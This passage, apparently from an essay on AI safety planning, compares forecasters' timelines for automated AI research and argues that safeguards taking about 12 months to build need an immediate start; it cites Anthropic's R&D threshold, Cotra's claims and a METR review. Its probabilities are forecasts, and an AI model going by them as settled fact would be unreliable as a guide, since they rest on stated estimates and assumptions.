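| Lifland | 16% | 30 months | 6.1 years |
| Halstead | 10% | 32 months | 9.5 years |

The three recent forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, and they cover only one capability, so applying their width to other capabilities is a guess. Their dates are also later than the ones the same forecasters gave in November, so they may understate how soon the early tail begins. But they come from stated probabilities rather than a list of well-known forecasting errors, and they imply margins close to those in the first table.

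For a capability forecast two years ahead and a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, all four rows imply starting work immediately. A better estimate of the tail wouldn't change that, whether the right margin is 14 months or 40. It would only show how much risk remains. Even with an immediate start, the capability has a 10% chance of arriving before the safeguard on the 2016 curve and a 21% chance on Kokotajlo's. Cutting the building time from 12 months to nine would lower these chances to 3% and 13%, so effort is better spent here on building faster than on improving the statistics.

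Tail estimates still matter for distant capabilities. When a capability is forecast to arrive in ten years, a planner who uses the 2016 curve can wait about three years before starting the same safeguard, while one who uses Halstead's should begin within a month.

Safeguards for automated AI research are well past that stage. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra writes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

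The next milestone may also be too close to leave time for a safety margin. In Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers arrives between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their full model gives a median of February 2027. A safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare, begun in December 2026, would be ready in December 2027, after several of those dates.
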